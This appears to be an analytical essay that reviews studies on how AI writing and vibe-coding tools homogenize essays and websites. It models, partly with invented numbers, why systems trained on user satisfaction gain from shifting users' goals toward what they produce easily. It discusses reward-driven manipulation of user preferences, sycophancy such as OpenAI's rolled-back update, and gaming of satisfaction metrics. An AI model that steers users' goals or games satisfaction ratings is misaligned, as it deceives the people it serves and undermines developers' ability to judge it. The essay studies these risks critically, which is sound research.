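Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used ordinary models without a built-in opinion. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to a group without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Of the 55, 28 took little or no text from it, including 12 who refused to have it write any of the essay. The researchers classed the other 27 as heavy users.

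Another AI model then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions.

That conclusion goes too far, because chance decided only who could use the model. People chose for themselves how heavily to use it, and someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be happier to hand the essay over. Suppose that 40 percent of people would write a neutral essay whatever tools they had, and that most of them like to let the model do the writing. These invented figures show what could happen:

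| | People | Neutral essays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| AI available, light use | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| AI available, heavy use | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| Everyone with AI available | 55 | 22 | 40% |

Neutral essays are 67 percent more common among heavy users than in the group without AI, almost exactly the rise in the real trial. Yet the model has not changed anyone's essay from a firm position to a neutral one. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 would avoid this problem, but it would make any real effect look smaller because some of the 55 barely used the model.

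In a survey, the heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the group without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. The same caution applies to these answers. The heavy users seem to have satisficed, at least on voice, since they could tell that the essays did not sound like them and accepted them anyway. A developer who saw only their satisfaction ratings would not have known that anything was missing.

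Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a more modest use of AI, revising a draft that a person has written. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Experts had commented on the drafts, and the students had revised them. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' own revisions show roughly what each writer would have done without AI.

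The students made small changes to their essays, in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, which the researchers interpreted as a shift toward support for self-driving cars. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut the number of pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, replacing first-person stories with impersonal argument.

In one case, a student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the comparison but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer made sense.

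The wider claim that models change the meaning even when asked for minimal edits is weaker than it sounds. The prompt for "minimal" edits actually told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The grammar prompt is a fairer test, but in the main version the model also received the expert's comments, which could ask for better claims or evidence. With the comments, the Google and OpenAI models changed the essays' meaning about three times as much, by one measure, as when they were asked only to revise for grammar. Some of the extra change may have come from following the expert's advice.

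The students never saw these revisions, so the experiment can show changes in what the essays say but not in what their writers want. A student who noticed the reversed comparison would presumably correct it. A student who checked only whether the new version sounded reasonable, as many of Bhat and colleagues' participants did, might accept a subtler change and perhaps come to defend it. No one has tested whether writers respond this way to the revised essays.

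Professionals also accept AI-written text, even when their reputations are at stake. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of some 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection tool classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and paid less attention to clarity and more to reproducibility. The paper's abstract reports a gap of a full point, which these averages do not support. The conference banned AI-written reviews, and senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names. But people who break such a rule may differ from those who follow it, and nobody asked the reviewers what they thought of the papers before a model wrote the review.

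### Does it help to think first?

If people lose their own ideas because they see the AI's too early, they should do better when they think first. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Timing Matters* by asking 60 people to come up with points supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

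| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Sense of ownership, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The differences in overlap and ownership were statistically significant, but the difference in the number of ideas could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.063). The ideas within each person's list were about equally varied in both groups.

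The result for overlap follows partly from the study's design. People in the second group wrote their first three ideas before seeing any of the AI's, so they could not have copied those three, which make up more than half of their average total. The overlap score also adds up the overlap with every suggestion a person requests, so it tends to rise with the number of suggestions. People who have the AI from the start have more time to request them. Comparing only the ideas people added after opening the AI would show whether thinking first had made them any more independent.

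Writing down three ideas before using the AI may still be useful, because it gives writers a record of their earlier thinking that they can go back to. But planning a piece yourself doesn't guarantee that it will be distinctive, judging by the stories that Hosanagar and Ahn's students planned and AI drafted.

Lee and colleagues published a larger trial in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026. As Penn State describes it, they gave professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and told them to work without AI, collaborate with it actively, or copy and paste its answers. Everyone then did a second task without AI. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online training module that argues for drafting by hand, reports 269 participants and describes active collaboration as writing a draft first and then refining it with AI. People who did this felt as much ownership of the result as people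 who had no AI, while those who copied and pasted felt much less.

The copy-and-paste group was also the most satisfied of the three right after the first task, but the least satisfied after the unaided task that followed. The drop may not mean they regretted their AI-written text, since writing unaided may just feel worse after AI has done the work. But a thumbs-up rating collected right after the first task would have recorded their satisfaction at its highest, when they had contributed almost nothing of their own.

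Writers' sense of ownership may depend more on whether they write before the AI does than on how much the AI contributes. In *PeerPen* (2026), an interview study of an AI tool for people who write to others in distress, the researchers infer this from a few participants' remarks. One participant, who wrote a response first and then used the AI to strengthen it, felt that each had done about half the work and was comfortable with that. Two others felt they had only cleaned up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to do the writing and have the AI refine it.

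A sense of ownership may not show that writers have kept their own goals. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays, some with AI help at the planning, drafting or revising stage. All three kinds of help reduced the writers' sense of ownership, with drafting help reducing it most and planning help only slightly. But people decide what to say during planning, so if an AI supplies the plan and the writer supplies the sentences, the essay may feel like the writer's own even though the AI chose its direction. Bhat and colleagues' participants likewise felt in control while the assistant was supplying their topics.

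In the drafting group, people wrote their own outline and the AI turned it into an essay for them to edit. The training module reports that they credited the AI with 57 percent of the text and 27 percent of the ideas. They edited more heavily than people revising their own prose, but they kept about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences. The same module describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Their edits moved the drafts toward their own style, but the results stayed much closer to the AI's. They nevertheless rated the edited texts as sounding just as much like themselves as their unaided writing did.

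Chi and colleagues (2026) had people reflect on what they wanted to do in their lives, then either write their own personal goals or retype goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were better written. Two weeks later, 73 percent of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 percent of those who had retyped the AI's. Differences in people's sense of ownership over the goals, which the researchers measured before anyone had a chance to act, accounted for about a third of that gap. The people who retyped the AI's goals had accepted a statement of what they wanted but were less committed to it. But they were assigned the AI's version, and people who choose it freely might become more attached to it.

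## Do people who build software with AI settle for what it built first?

People can read all of an essay that an AI writes, but when an AI builds them an app, they usually see only the screens. Many of the AI's choices are in code they never open. Programmers call building software this way vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". For *Vibe coding* (2025), Sarkar and Drosos watched recorded sessions and found that builders repeatedly ask for something, skim or run the result, and ask for a change. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of 239 sources, lists six different ideas of what the term covers.

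Website builders such as Lovable typically produce a single finished result for each request. A user who asks for a bakery site may not mention fonts, the order of the sections or how the owner will update her opening hours, so the system chooses a default for each.

Many builders enjoy leaving decisions to the AI. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 online posts with more than 5,000 comments and interviewed 11 people who had tried vibe coding. They found that the AI often makes the larger decisions about features and design as well as writing the code. One interviewee described handing over so many decisions as "sort of intoxicating".

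### Requirements that nobody typed

Sarkar and Drosos describe a developer who was building an exchange-rate app and asked for historical rates. The developer wanted rates for a range of dates but didn't say so, and the system built a picker for a single date. That seemed good enough, so the developer moved on. When the developer later asked explicitly for a date range in another part of the app, the new code still fetched rates for only one date, which the developer blamed on the earlier choice.

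Sarkar and Drosos call this context momentum, meaning that earlier prompts and outputs push later code in the same direction. The developer later asked for a range again, so the goal had not changed. The developer had settled for a good-enough first result, which then made the original goal harder to reach. This is a single case, though, and it relies on the developer's own diagnosis of the fault.

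Asking the system again may not reveal that a request left something open. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models write short programs from descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all well behind today's best. For each description, they collected ten programs from each model and ran them on the same inputs. On the altered versions of one standard set of tasks, all ten programs from a model behaved identically in 50 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and type of alteration.

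All ten were wrong on 23 to 55 percent of the altered tasks, compared with roughly one in ten of the originals. The altered descriptions no longer specified which program was right, so "wrong" is a little harsh. But a user who asked again, hoping to see another option, would often have got the same one, with no hint that others existed.

Defaults this consistent could push many users in the same direction, as steering requires, though not necessarily toward whatever is easy to produce.

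### Seventy-three websites from one course

*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) looked for shared defaults in finished websites. The sites came from a graded assignment in a master's course at the University of Washington, in which each student built a promotional site for a different real business, such as a taco truck, yoga studio or veterinary clinic. The instructions strongly recommended Lovable but allowed other AI tools, and the analysis covers 73 homepages regardless of the tool used.

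The students had an incentive to be original, because the grading rubric rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics". They also had to show the site to someone from the business and to a potential customer, then make changes.

The researchers used DINOv3, a vision model, to turn a screenshot of each homepage into an embedding. They then scored the similarity of all 2,628 pairs on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings. The average pair scored 22.8, but the typical site's closest match scored 49. The two most similar sites, which different students had made for two IT consultancies, scored 86. Nobody has yet checked how well these scores match people's sense of which pages look alike.

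A clustering program sorted 64 of the 73 sites into six styles. The most common, with 21 sites, had a large banner above a grid of identical boxes, much like the page the baker got. Two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app all had this layout. The six styles are only a rough description, since other reasonable settings of the program gave three to twelve.

The study's main result, that the 73 sites amount to roughly a dozen designs, comes from a measure that needs no clusters:

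- Effective number of designs = 1 ÷ (average squared similarity)

The average covers every pairing of sites, including each site with itself, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1. The score would be 73 if the 73 sites had nothing in common and 1 if they were all identical. The students' sites scored 12.0.

It would be easy to picture a dozen templates, each used about six times, but the number doesn't mean that. Suppose that every pair of sites had exactly the average similarity of 0.228, with no near-copies and no clusters at all. The score would still be only about 15:

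- 1 ÷ (1/73 + 72/73 × 0.228²) ≈ 15

Most of the fall from 73 to 12 comes from a mild resemblance across all the pages, which small-business homepages might well share however people made them. The researchers also contrast the 12 designs with an effective 21.6 kinds of business, but the two numbers are not on the same scale, because the second treats any two kinds of business as having nothing in common. When the researchers compared only the top screen of each page, the effective number of designs rose to 24.2, so the sites probably differed more in the part that visitors see first.

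The study has no comparison group, such as sites built by similar students without AI, by design agencies or with ordinary template services. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research that found web design became more uniform after 2007, long before these tools existed. The students also shared lectures and examples, and some pasted assignment text into their prompts. The results therefore don't show how much of the resemblance came from the model, the platform's templates or the students' own preferences. The researchers plan to apply the same measures to agency-made and template sites.

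### What nine builders said and typed

Some students recorded their first building session and talked through it as they worked. Nine recordings were usable, though one of those builders worked by hand and another's session lasted only six minutes. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the first round of coding on the recordings, and people have not finished checking its work.

Six of the builders said aloud what they wanted before typing a prompt. Across eight such occasions, they voiced 38 intentions and typed 27 of them. The 11 they left out included a wish to use no AI-generated images, the kind of requirement that a default will override. People probably also leave things out when they brief a human designer, but the study has no figure for that.

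The prompts also changed as the sessions went on:

| | Opening prompts | Later prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the system to build something | 100% | 11% |
| Asked for a small adjustment, such as a more modern look | 0% | 56% |

These percentages come from only 25 prompts, and those in the second column are consistent with 2 and 10 prompts out of 18. The first column could hardly have come out differently, because an opening prompt has to ask for a site and can't ask for a more modern version of a page that doesn't exist yet.

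Builders judged the AI's output aloud 440 times. Of these judgments, 185 concerned whether something worked, 154 how it looked, and 64 whether it suited the business. Only 15, or 3.4 percent, mentioned originality. Builders let something go 39 times, mostly late in the session, with remarks such as "we will leave it for now". People who say that usually still want something better, so these builders seem to have accepted a good-enough result rather than changed their goal. Builders also pointed out 92 faults, and for 34 of them said nothing positive afterwards to suggest that they had fixed the problem.

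The students apparently still cared about originality. Of 78 written reflections, 48 discussed it, and many described deliberate attempts to achieve it. One student had "intentionally avoided flashy colors and generic AI visuals" for a barbershop. The reflections counted toward the course, so students had a reason to sound concerned. Still, Boussioux and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for how people could want an original site and rarely check whether they had one. Each student was judging one site without the others to compare it with. Feedback didn't help either, since no owner or customer in 65 written accounts of it asked for a site that looked less like other sites.

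A survey of 58 of the students found that they felt largely in control, with an average of 67 out of 100. They were also very satisfied with the AI (6.4 out of 7) and thought their sites were good (6.1 out of 7). None of these ratings tracked how unusual a site was:

| Rating | Correlation with originality |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.06 |
| Satisfaction | 0.00 |
| Quality | 0.13 |

The sample is too small to rule out weak relationships. The correlation for control, for instance, could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.20 to 0.32.

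Boussioux and colleagues call this condition "authored ignorance", in which people feel they directed a design but cannot tell how generic it is. However, the survey never asked students how original they thought their sites were. There is also no strong reason to expect control and originality to go together, since someone in control may choose a conventional site on purpose. The satisfaction result matters more here because the assignment asked for distinctive sites, and a developer who saw only the students' satisfaction ratings could not have told which students had made them.

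### Do smaller requests mean a smaller goal?

The baker also started by asking for a whole site and ended up asking for warmer colours. Requests can get smaller like this without the goal changing.

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a fixed goal. Participants saw a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe, and told GPT-5 how to recreate it in code. In each of 15 rounds, a participant, usually a new one, chose the better of the last two versions and gave an instruction for improving it. The instructions averaged about 18 words and used plain terms such as "make", "body" and "head". When people led the process, other participants rated the later pictures up to 23 percent closer to the original. Ten people who worked alone through all 15 rounds did about as well.

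So a series of small requests can be ordinary refinement. But these participants could see the target throughout, whereas the baker has to remember hers while looking at something else. The participants could also go back to the previous version. When Hu and colleagues removed that option for a new group, so that every change carried forward, the final pictures scored about 16 percent lower. Builders may likewise find it harder to keep to their original goal when each result replaces the one before it.

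Some builders keep their requests small because they have learned what the tool can't do. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), an interview study, one participant worried that the AI might "just forget part of the request" if asked for too big a change. That participant may still have wanted the bigger change.

Builders' goals can grow even as their requests get smaller. In every session that Sarkar and Drosos analysed, the builder's ideas expanded beyond the original plan. One builder tested a chat app and realised that it needed a stop button. Another removed a completion-rate box that the AI had added without being asked. A third decided to animate a diagram while making it.

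Sarkar and Drosos suggest that this last idea depended on the code the AI had written, and that different code might have led to different ideas. If so, the first output shaped the goal by giving the builder something to add to. Nobody gave the builder a different version to start from, so this could be either discovery or anchoring. The sessions were also public videos by people who could already program, and who may be more willing to overrule the AI than a baker making her first website.

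### Early choices that developers undo

Professional developers often have to live with their early choices, but they also know how to reverse them. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, a study for the software engineering conference ICSE, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals each spend an hour on their own projects. They split the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or prompting a model, and judged whether each one involved a cognitive bias. They also noted which actions the developers later undid, redid or threw away.

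| | Actions | Judged biased | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a model | 808 | 456 (56.4%) | 238 (29.5%) |
| Not involving a model | 1,205 | 527 (43.7%) | 267 (22.2%) |

The paper's abstract instead describes the 56.4 percent as the share of all biased actions that involved a model. By the paper's own counts, that share is 46.4 percent (456 of 983).

The gap between the two rows doesn't show that models make developers more biased. The developers decided when to use a model, and may have turned to one for the harder or duller parts of the job, where they would have cut corners anyway. The people who labeled the actions could also see when a model was involved, which may have influenced their labels. The study's statistical tests assume that the actions are independent, but the same 14 people produced all 2,013 of them.

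One category, fixation, is broader than the design fixation in the coffee cup experiment. It covers sticking to an initial assumption despite new information, contrary evidence or a change in scope. Zhou and colleagues include anchoring in it, along with the sunk cost fallacy and continuing with a plan because it is under way. They found fixation in 76 actions that involved a model, and the developers reversed 33 of them (43.4 percent), the highest rate among the common categories.

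Developers clearly do reverse some early commitments within an hour, but reversing a step is different from recovering a goal. One developer pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file, hit an error, and kept duplicating the same code until she noticed that the file path was wrong. Her goal throughout was to read the file. The reversal rate may also be inflated, because fixation is easier to recognise once it has caused a visible failure. A developer who happily kept an unsuitable first design might not have looked fixated.

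That could also explain why the researchers never saw anyone "resort to default", their category for preferring a default and not seeking alternatives. People who don't notice they had a choice may not do anything an observer can classify. A developer might also accept code and reverse it twenty minutes later, which matters if acceptance is used to measure satisfaction.

### From the first prompt to the architecture

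In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find where in the vibe coding process websites become alike. They divide the process into choosing a tool, writing the first prompt, generating the code, viewing the page, refining it through feedback and, for some people, publishing it. In their account, the first prompt and the refinement stage matter most. If the first prompt is vague, the model fills the gaps with common patterns, which the user then either challenges or accepts during refinement.

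The researchers give the example of a website for a Japanese retail chain. Japanese web pages often contain a lot of information, but the models they show produced sparse, minimalist layouts and justified them as a Japanese preference. A user without much technical confidence may accept such a page because it looks professional and changing it takes work. The researchers call this the "good enough" trap, and it would be a form of satisficing. They also suggest that people who accept results without checking them may come to see the model's choices as their own goal and lose interest in alternatives, which would be a change in what they want.

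Shin and colleagues drew this account from 63 articles, forum threads and other sources, and from one researcher's week of trying six tools. Only one of the six, Replit, requested more detail when a prompt was too short. They ran no experiment with users, so their account of how goals change is a hypothesis. If it is right, builders who accept the first page should become less interested in other designs than builders who saw several, even when switching is free and effortless.

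Some evidence suggests that AI can broaden what people ask for. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people made 130 comparisons between requirements they had written and a model's revisions of them. They generally preferred the revisions. In 43 percent of the comparisons, they said the model had correctly raised something they had not mentioned, and in 35 percent, that it had helped them understand their own requirement.

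This could be discovery, which is the opposite of narrowing. But some people may have agreed to sensible additions that they never wanted, as the essay writer P15 did. A study could help distinguish discovery from mere agreement by asking people to list everything they want before they see the revision, and then to rank the additions against that list.

Controlled experiments on software requirements tend to fix the goal in advance. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) randomly assigned 72 people to one of two programming tasks and one of three levels of specification. Everyone used ChatGPT and received a new requirement after their first submission. This design suits a study of faulty code, but because the researchers supplied both the task and the new requirement, participants had no goals of their own for the AI to change. No known experiment measures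 what people want from their own software before and after they see a randomly assigned first version.

Even less is known about a program's architecture, meaning its underlying structure and the components it relies on. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, notes that coding agents can add outside libraries as part of a larger job without asking the user to approve each one. Researchers have paid little attention to which libraries the agents pick or whether they tell the user. These choices can last longer than a colour scheme because later code comes to depend on them.

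*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) argues that teams should consider how well models write code for a technology before they adopt it. A team that follows this advice knowingly lets what is easy to build with AI influence its plans, and it can weigh the benefit against what it gives up. If an agent makes the same choice unprompted, its user may end up with the same software without knowing there was a choice.

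## Why could a system judged by satisfaction gain from changing the user's goal?

A coding agent may pick the same library every time simply because that library appears so often in its training data. Training on satisfaction could add another reason. A system's satisfaction score can rise when the system gets better at making what people already want, but also when people come to want something it already makes well.

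*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in news recommendation. If developers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts readers' clicks, it can score higher by getting better at prediction or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. The researchers call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's outputs change the inputs it later receives. The site's audience may change, for instance because hard-to-predict readers leave, or the same readers may develop different interests. Such shifts can also be useful, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

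Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that this could be because they have more content available or because people who hold them engage more strongly. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences toward the same point, and one trained only on immediate engagement did so less strongly. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

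### The baker's site in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system can make an acceptable hand-drawn site 50 percent of the time and an acceptable standard page 90 percent of the time. The baker asks for the hand-drawn site. The system can attempt it or show her a standard page first. If it shows her the standard page, there is a 40 percent chance that she decides she wants that instead. Otherwise, she gives that turn a zero and asks for the hand-drawn site again. Each turn that satisfies her scores one point.

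If n more turns follow the first, the expected scores are:

- Attempting the drawn site: 0.5 × (1 + n)
- Showing the standard page: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) × n = 0.4 + 0.66n

The last column of the table counts only the points that come from drawn sites, which are what she originally asked for.

| Later turns | Attempt the drawn site | Show the standard page | Part of that score that serves her original goal |
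|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

With no later turns, attempting the drawn site scores higher than the standard page. With just one later turn, the standard page scores higher. With four, it scores 3.04 against 2.5, even though it meets her original goal less than half as well.

To see what drives the result, call the chance of an acceptable drawn site a, the chance of an acceptable standard page b, and the chance of winning her over p:

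- Advantage of showing the standard page = (p − a) + n × p × (b − a)

The first part is the immediate gain or loss, here a loss of 0.1. The second is the return on later turns, here 0.16 per turn.

The system would earn the same points if the baker had only settled for the standard page, at least until she tried again to get the drawn site. If she instead found that the page suits her customers better, the 1.2 in the table understates how well the system served her.

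### How far ahead the training looks

Developers could avoid the problem by training only on people's reactions to a single response, but only as long as the baker is hard to win over. If the standard page won her over 60 percent of the time, it would score 0.6 on the first turn, higher than the drawn site's 0.5.

| Chance that the standard page wins her over | Later turns needed for it to score higher |
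|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 5% | 23 |

Training on single responses therefore protects people who are hard to persuade, but not those who will accept a polished standard page more often than the system can make what they asked for. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, similarly objects that preference ratings favour responses that feel supportive in the moment, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes, which developers rarely measure.

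Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how both sides can be right. A longer horizon allows kinds of influence that take many steps, and it leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh any early loss. They prove the second point for a simplified case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, chance plays no part, and the change is permanent. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy involves changing them.

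But a longer horizon can also capture harms that a short one misses. For example, clickbait gets clicks right away but can make people trust the site less over time. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The baker's regret might also come late. Suppose she notices after four later turns that the other bakeries in town have the same page. From then on she is happy with only 20 percent of what the system gives her, and she has no time to start over. The standard page's lead, which had reached 0.54, now shrinks by 0.12 per turn. The system gains from showing that page if the training counts between one and eight later turns, but no longer gains at nine. A developer who went from counting one turn to counting five, hoping to catch this sort of regret, would have made things worse. One of Carroll and colleagues' worked cases follows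 the same pattern, with influence benefiting the system only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

Some developers already train on more than the next reply. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The team built a model that makes 39 predictions about a user's behaviour, from agreeing with the chatbot to coming back within a few days, and used a weighted mix of these predictions to choose better replies to train on.

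Learning directly from whether users returned days later proved difficult. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return alone improved retention less than half as much as the mix did. Choosing replies only to get users to agree gave 95 percent of the mix's improvement. A developer can therefore pursue a long-term outcome through an immediate reaction that accompanies it, and training can create a long-term incentive without optimizing far ahead. In a live test, the mix also brought more users back. Zhu and colleagues chose the mix partly to avoid harmful ways of raising retention, such as mere agreeableness, and they did not measure whether users' goals changed.

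### What the argument needs

The argument depends on four conditions:

1. Users have to be movable. If p is zero, showing the standard page costs half a point and earns nothing back.
2. The new goal has to be easier to serve than the old one. A botched standard page presumably wins nobody over, so p can't be higher than b. If standard pages were no easier to make than drawn ones, both parts of the formula would be zero or negative.
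3. People have to give their feedback after the goal has moved. If the baker's original wishes decided the score, showing the standard page would lose however many turns followed.
4. The training method has to be able to find the strategy. It needs to try the standard page on enough people and then give it credit for the good ratings that come later.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives two conditions for systems that choose content. The content has to influence the user's opinion, and the changed opinion has to affect the system's objective. These are close to the first and third conditions here.

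The third condition is common in practice. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning count each click as a success by the user's standards at that moment. Language models are usually trained on comparisons that people make after reading the responses, when any persuasion has already happened. But paid annotators often judge answers to somebody else's request, so they may have no goal of their own to shift. Thumbs-up clicks and decisions to keep an edit come from the person whose project it is, so they are more likely to reflect a goal the system has changed.

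Opinionated autocomplete shifted people's stated views in experiments, which gives the first condition some support. But no known study has measured p for an ordinary system and an easier alternative, and the example depends heavily on its value.

### Which training methods find the incentive?

The baker's example shows only that an incentive exists. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise a system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learning method if, given enough capacity and training, the method would learn that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A system pursues the incentive when it behaves that way. Changing the training method can therefore reveal an incentive that had been hidden for years, even if the score stays the same.

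In one of the very simple tests the researchers built for this, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Whatever it did last time, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The program is set to learn only from the current round, so it should defect. If it learns to cooperate, the training has revealed an incentive to invest in the future. Showing the baker the standard page when p is 0.4 likewise gives up a little now for more later.

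Ordinary learning methods almost always passed the test by defecting. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still learning only from its current reward. A program that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher, which makes it more likely to be copied. A second test, in which a bad guess about one number made another number easier to guess next time, gave similar results.

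Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's value, failed without any copying. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. Because it usually repeats its last move, it can attribute points from earlier cooperation to its current cooperation. It learned to cooperate only when the researchers started it in a particular way; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers grew more interested in whatever type of article the program put at the top, and visited more often if they liked it. The researchers ran 20 programs at a time, and in some runs they regularly copied the most accurate ones. Copying made the programs accurate sooner and made readers' interests change faster and further. The gain in accuracy explained only part of this change. Among equally accurate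 programs, those from copied populations changed readers more when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when it was below. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive to change readers' interests.

The researchers built the effect on readers into the site, so the experiment shows that a training method can enlarge such an effect, but it doesn't measure how easily real readers change. The result also depended on the settings, and held when the mix of readers changed faster than each reader's interests did. The programs tested were tiny and very different from modern generative systems.

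The researchers tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping. It moves each program to a different copy of its environment every round, so the next program there gets the benefit of its investments. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, but it made little difference on the toy news site. The researchers think it suited the site poorly because the copies become different over time, and what a program has learned about one set of readers may be wrong for another.

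### Choosing between versions

Companies do something similar to this copying when they test several versions of a product and keep the one users like best. Suppose a company has two versions of a website builder, neither of which plans anything. One always attempts what the user asks for, while the other tends to open with a standard page because it happened to pick up that habit in training.

Over five turns, users are happy with 50 percent of the first version's outputs and 61 percent of the second's. A test with 200 users on each version would almost always detect a gap that large. The company launches the second version and builds the next one from it. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting fewer hand-drawn websites or knowing that the habit exists.

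OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chooses between versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI combines many small changes into one update and tries promising updates on a small number of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the product. In April 2025 it launched an update that those users liked, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering.

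That problem was flattery rather than changed goals, and the quick reversal suggests that companies do correct bad versions. But people can see flattery in a transcript and complain about it, while a baker who has come to like her standard page has no reason to complain.

Testing can favour easy work even when no version of the model pushes users toward it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which people ask a model to draft emails. Everyone starts with a routine request, such as rescheduling a meeting. If the draft is unusable, they leave. If it is usable but generic, they make another routine request. If it is excellent, they trust the model with something difficult, such as raising a concern about their team's direction. The company counts a draft as a success if the user copies it.

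| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Excellent drafts, routine requests | 10% | 80% |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Average success over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The newer model is at least as good at both kinds of email, but it loses the test because its users attempt harder ones. If both models had been given the older model's second-round requests, the newer one would have scored about 4 percentage points higher. The change in what people asked for lowered its score by about 16 points. A company that used this test to choose a model would therefore keep the one whose users ask for less.

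Li adds that a model can also raise its score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks. But people who keep making routine requests haven't necessarily lowered their goals, since they may just be writing the difficult emails themselves.

### Would users, rivals or better models prevent it?

Users who ask for one thing and get another might leave. Suppose everyone the standard page fails to win over leaves for good, and nobody else does. Over n later turns, showing the standard page then scores 0.4 + 0.36n, which is always less than the 0.5 + 0.5n from giving users what they asked for. But with four later turns, the standard page still scores higher if fewer than 45 percent of the disappointed users leave.

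A bad drawn site can also drive people away. If users leave after any failure, whatever the system was attempting, the standard page scores 1.64 over five turns and the drawn site 0.97. People won over by the standard page stay longer because they want something the system rarely gets wrong. The risk of losing users therefore counts against the standard page only if people mind getting the wrong thing a good deal more than getting a poor version of the right thing.

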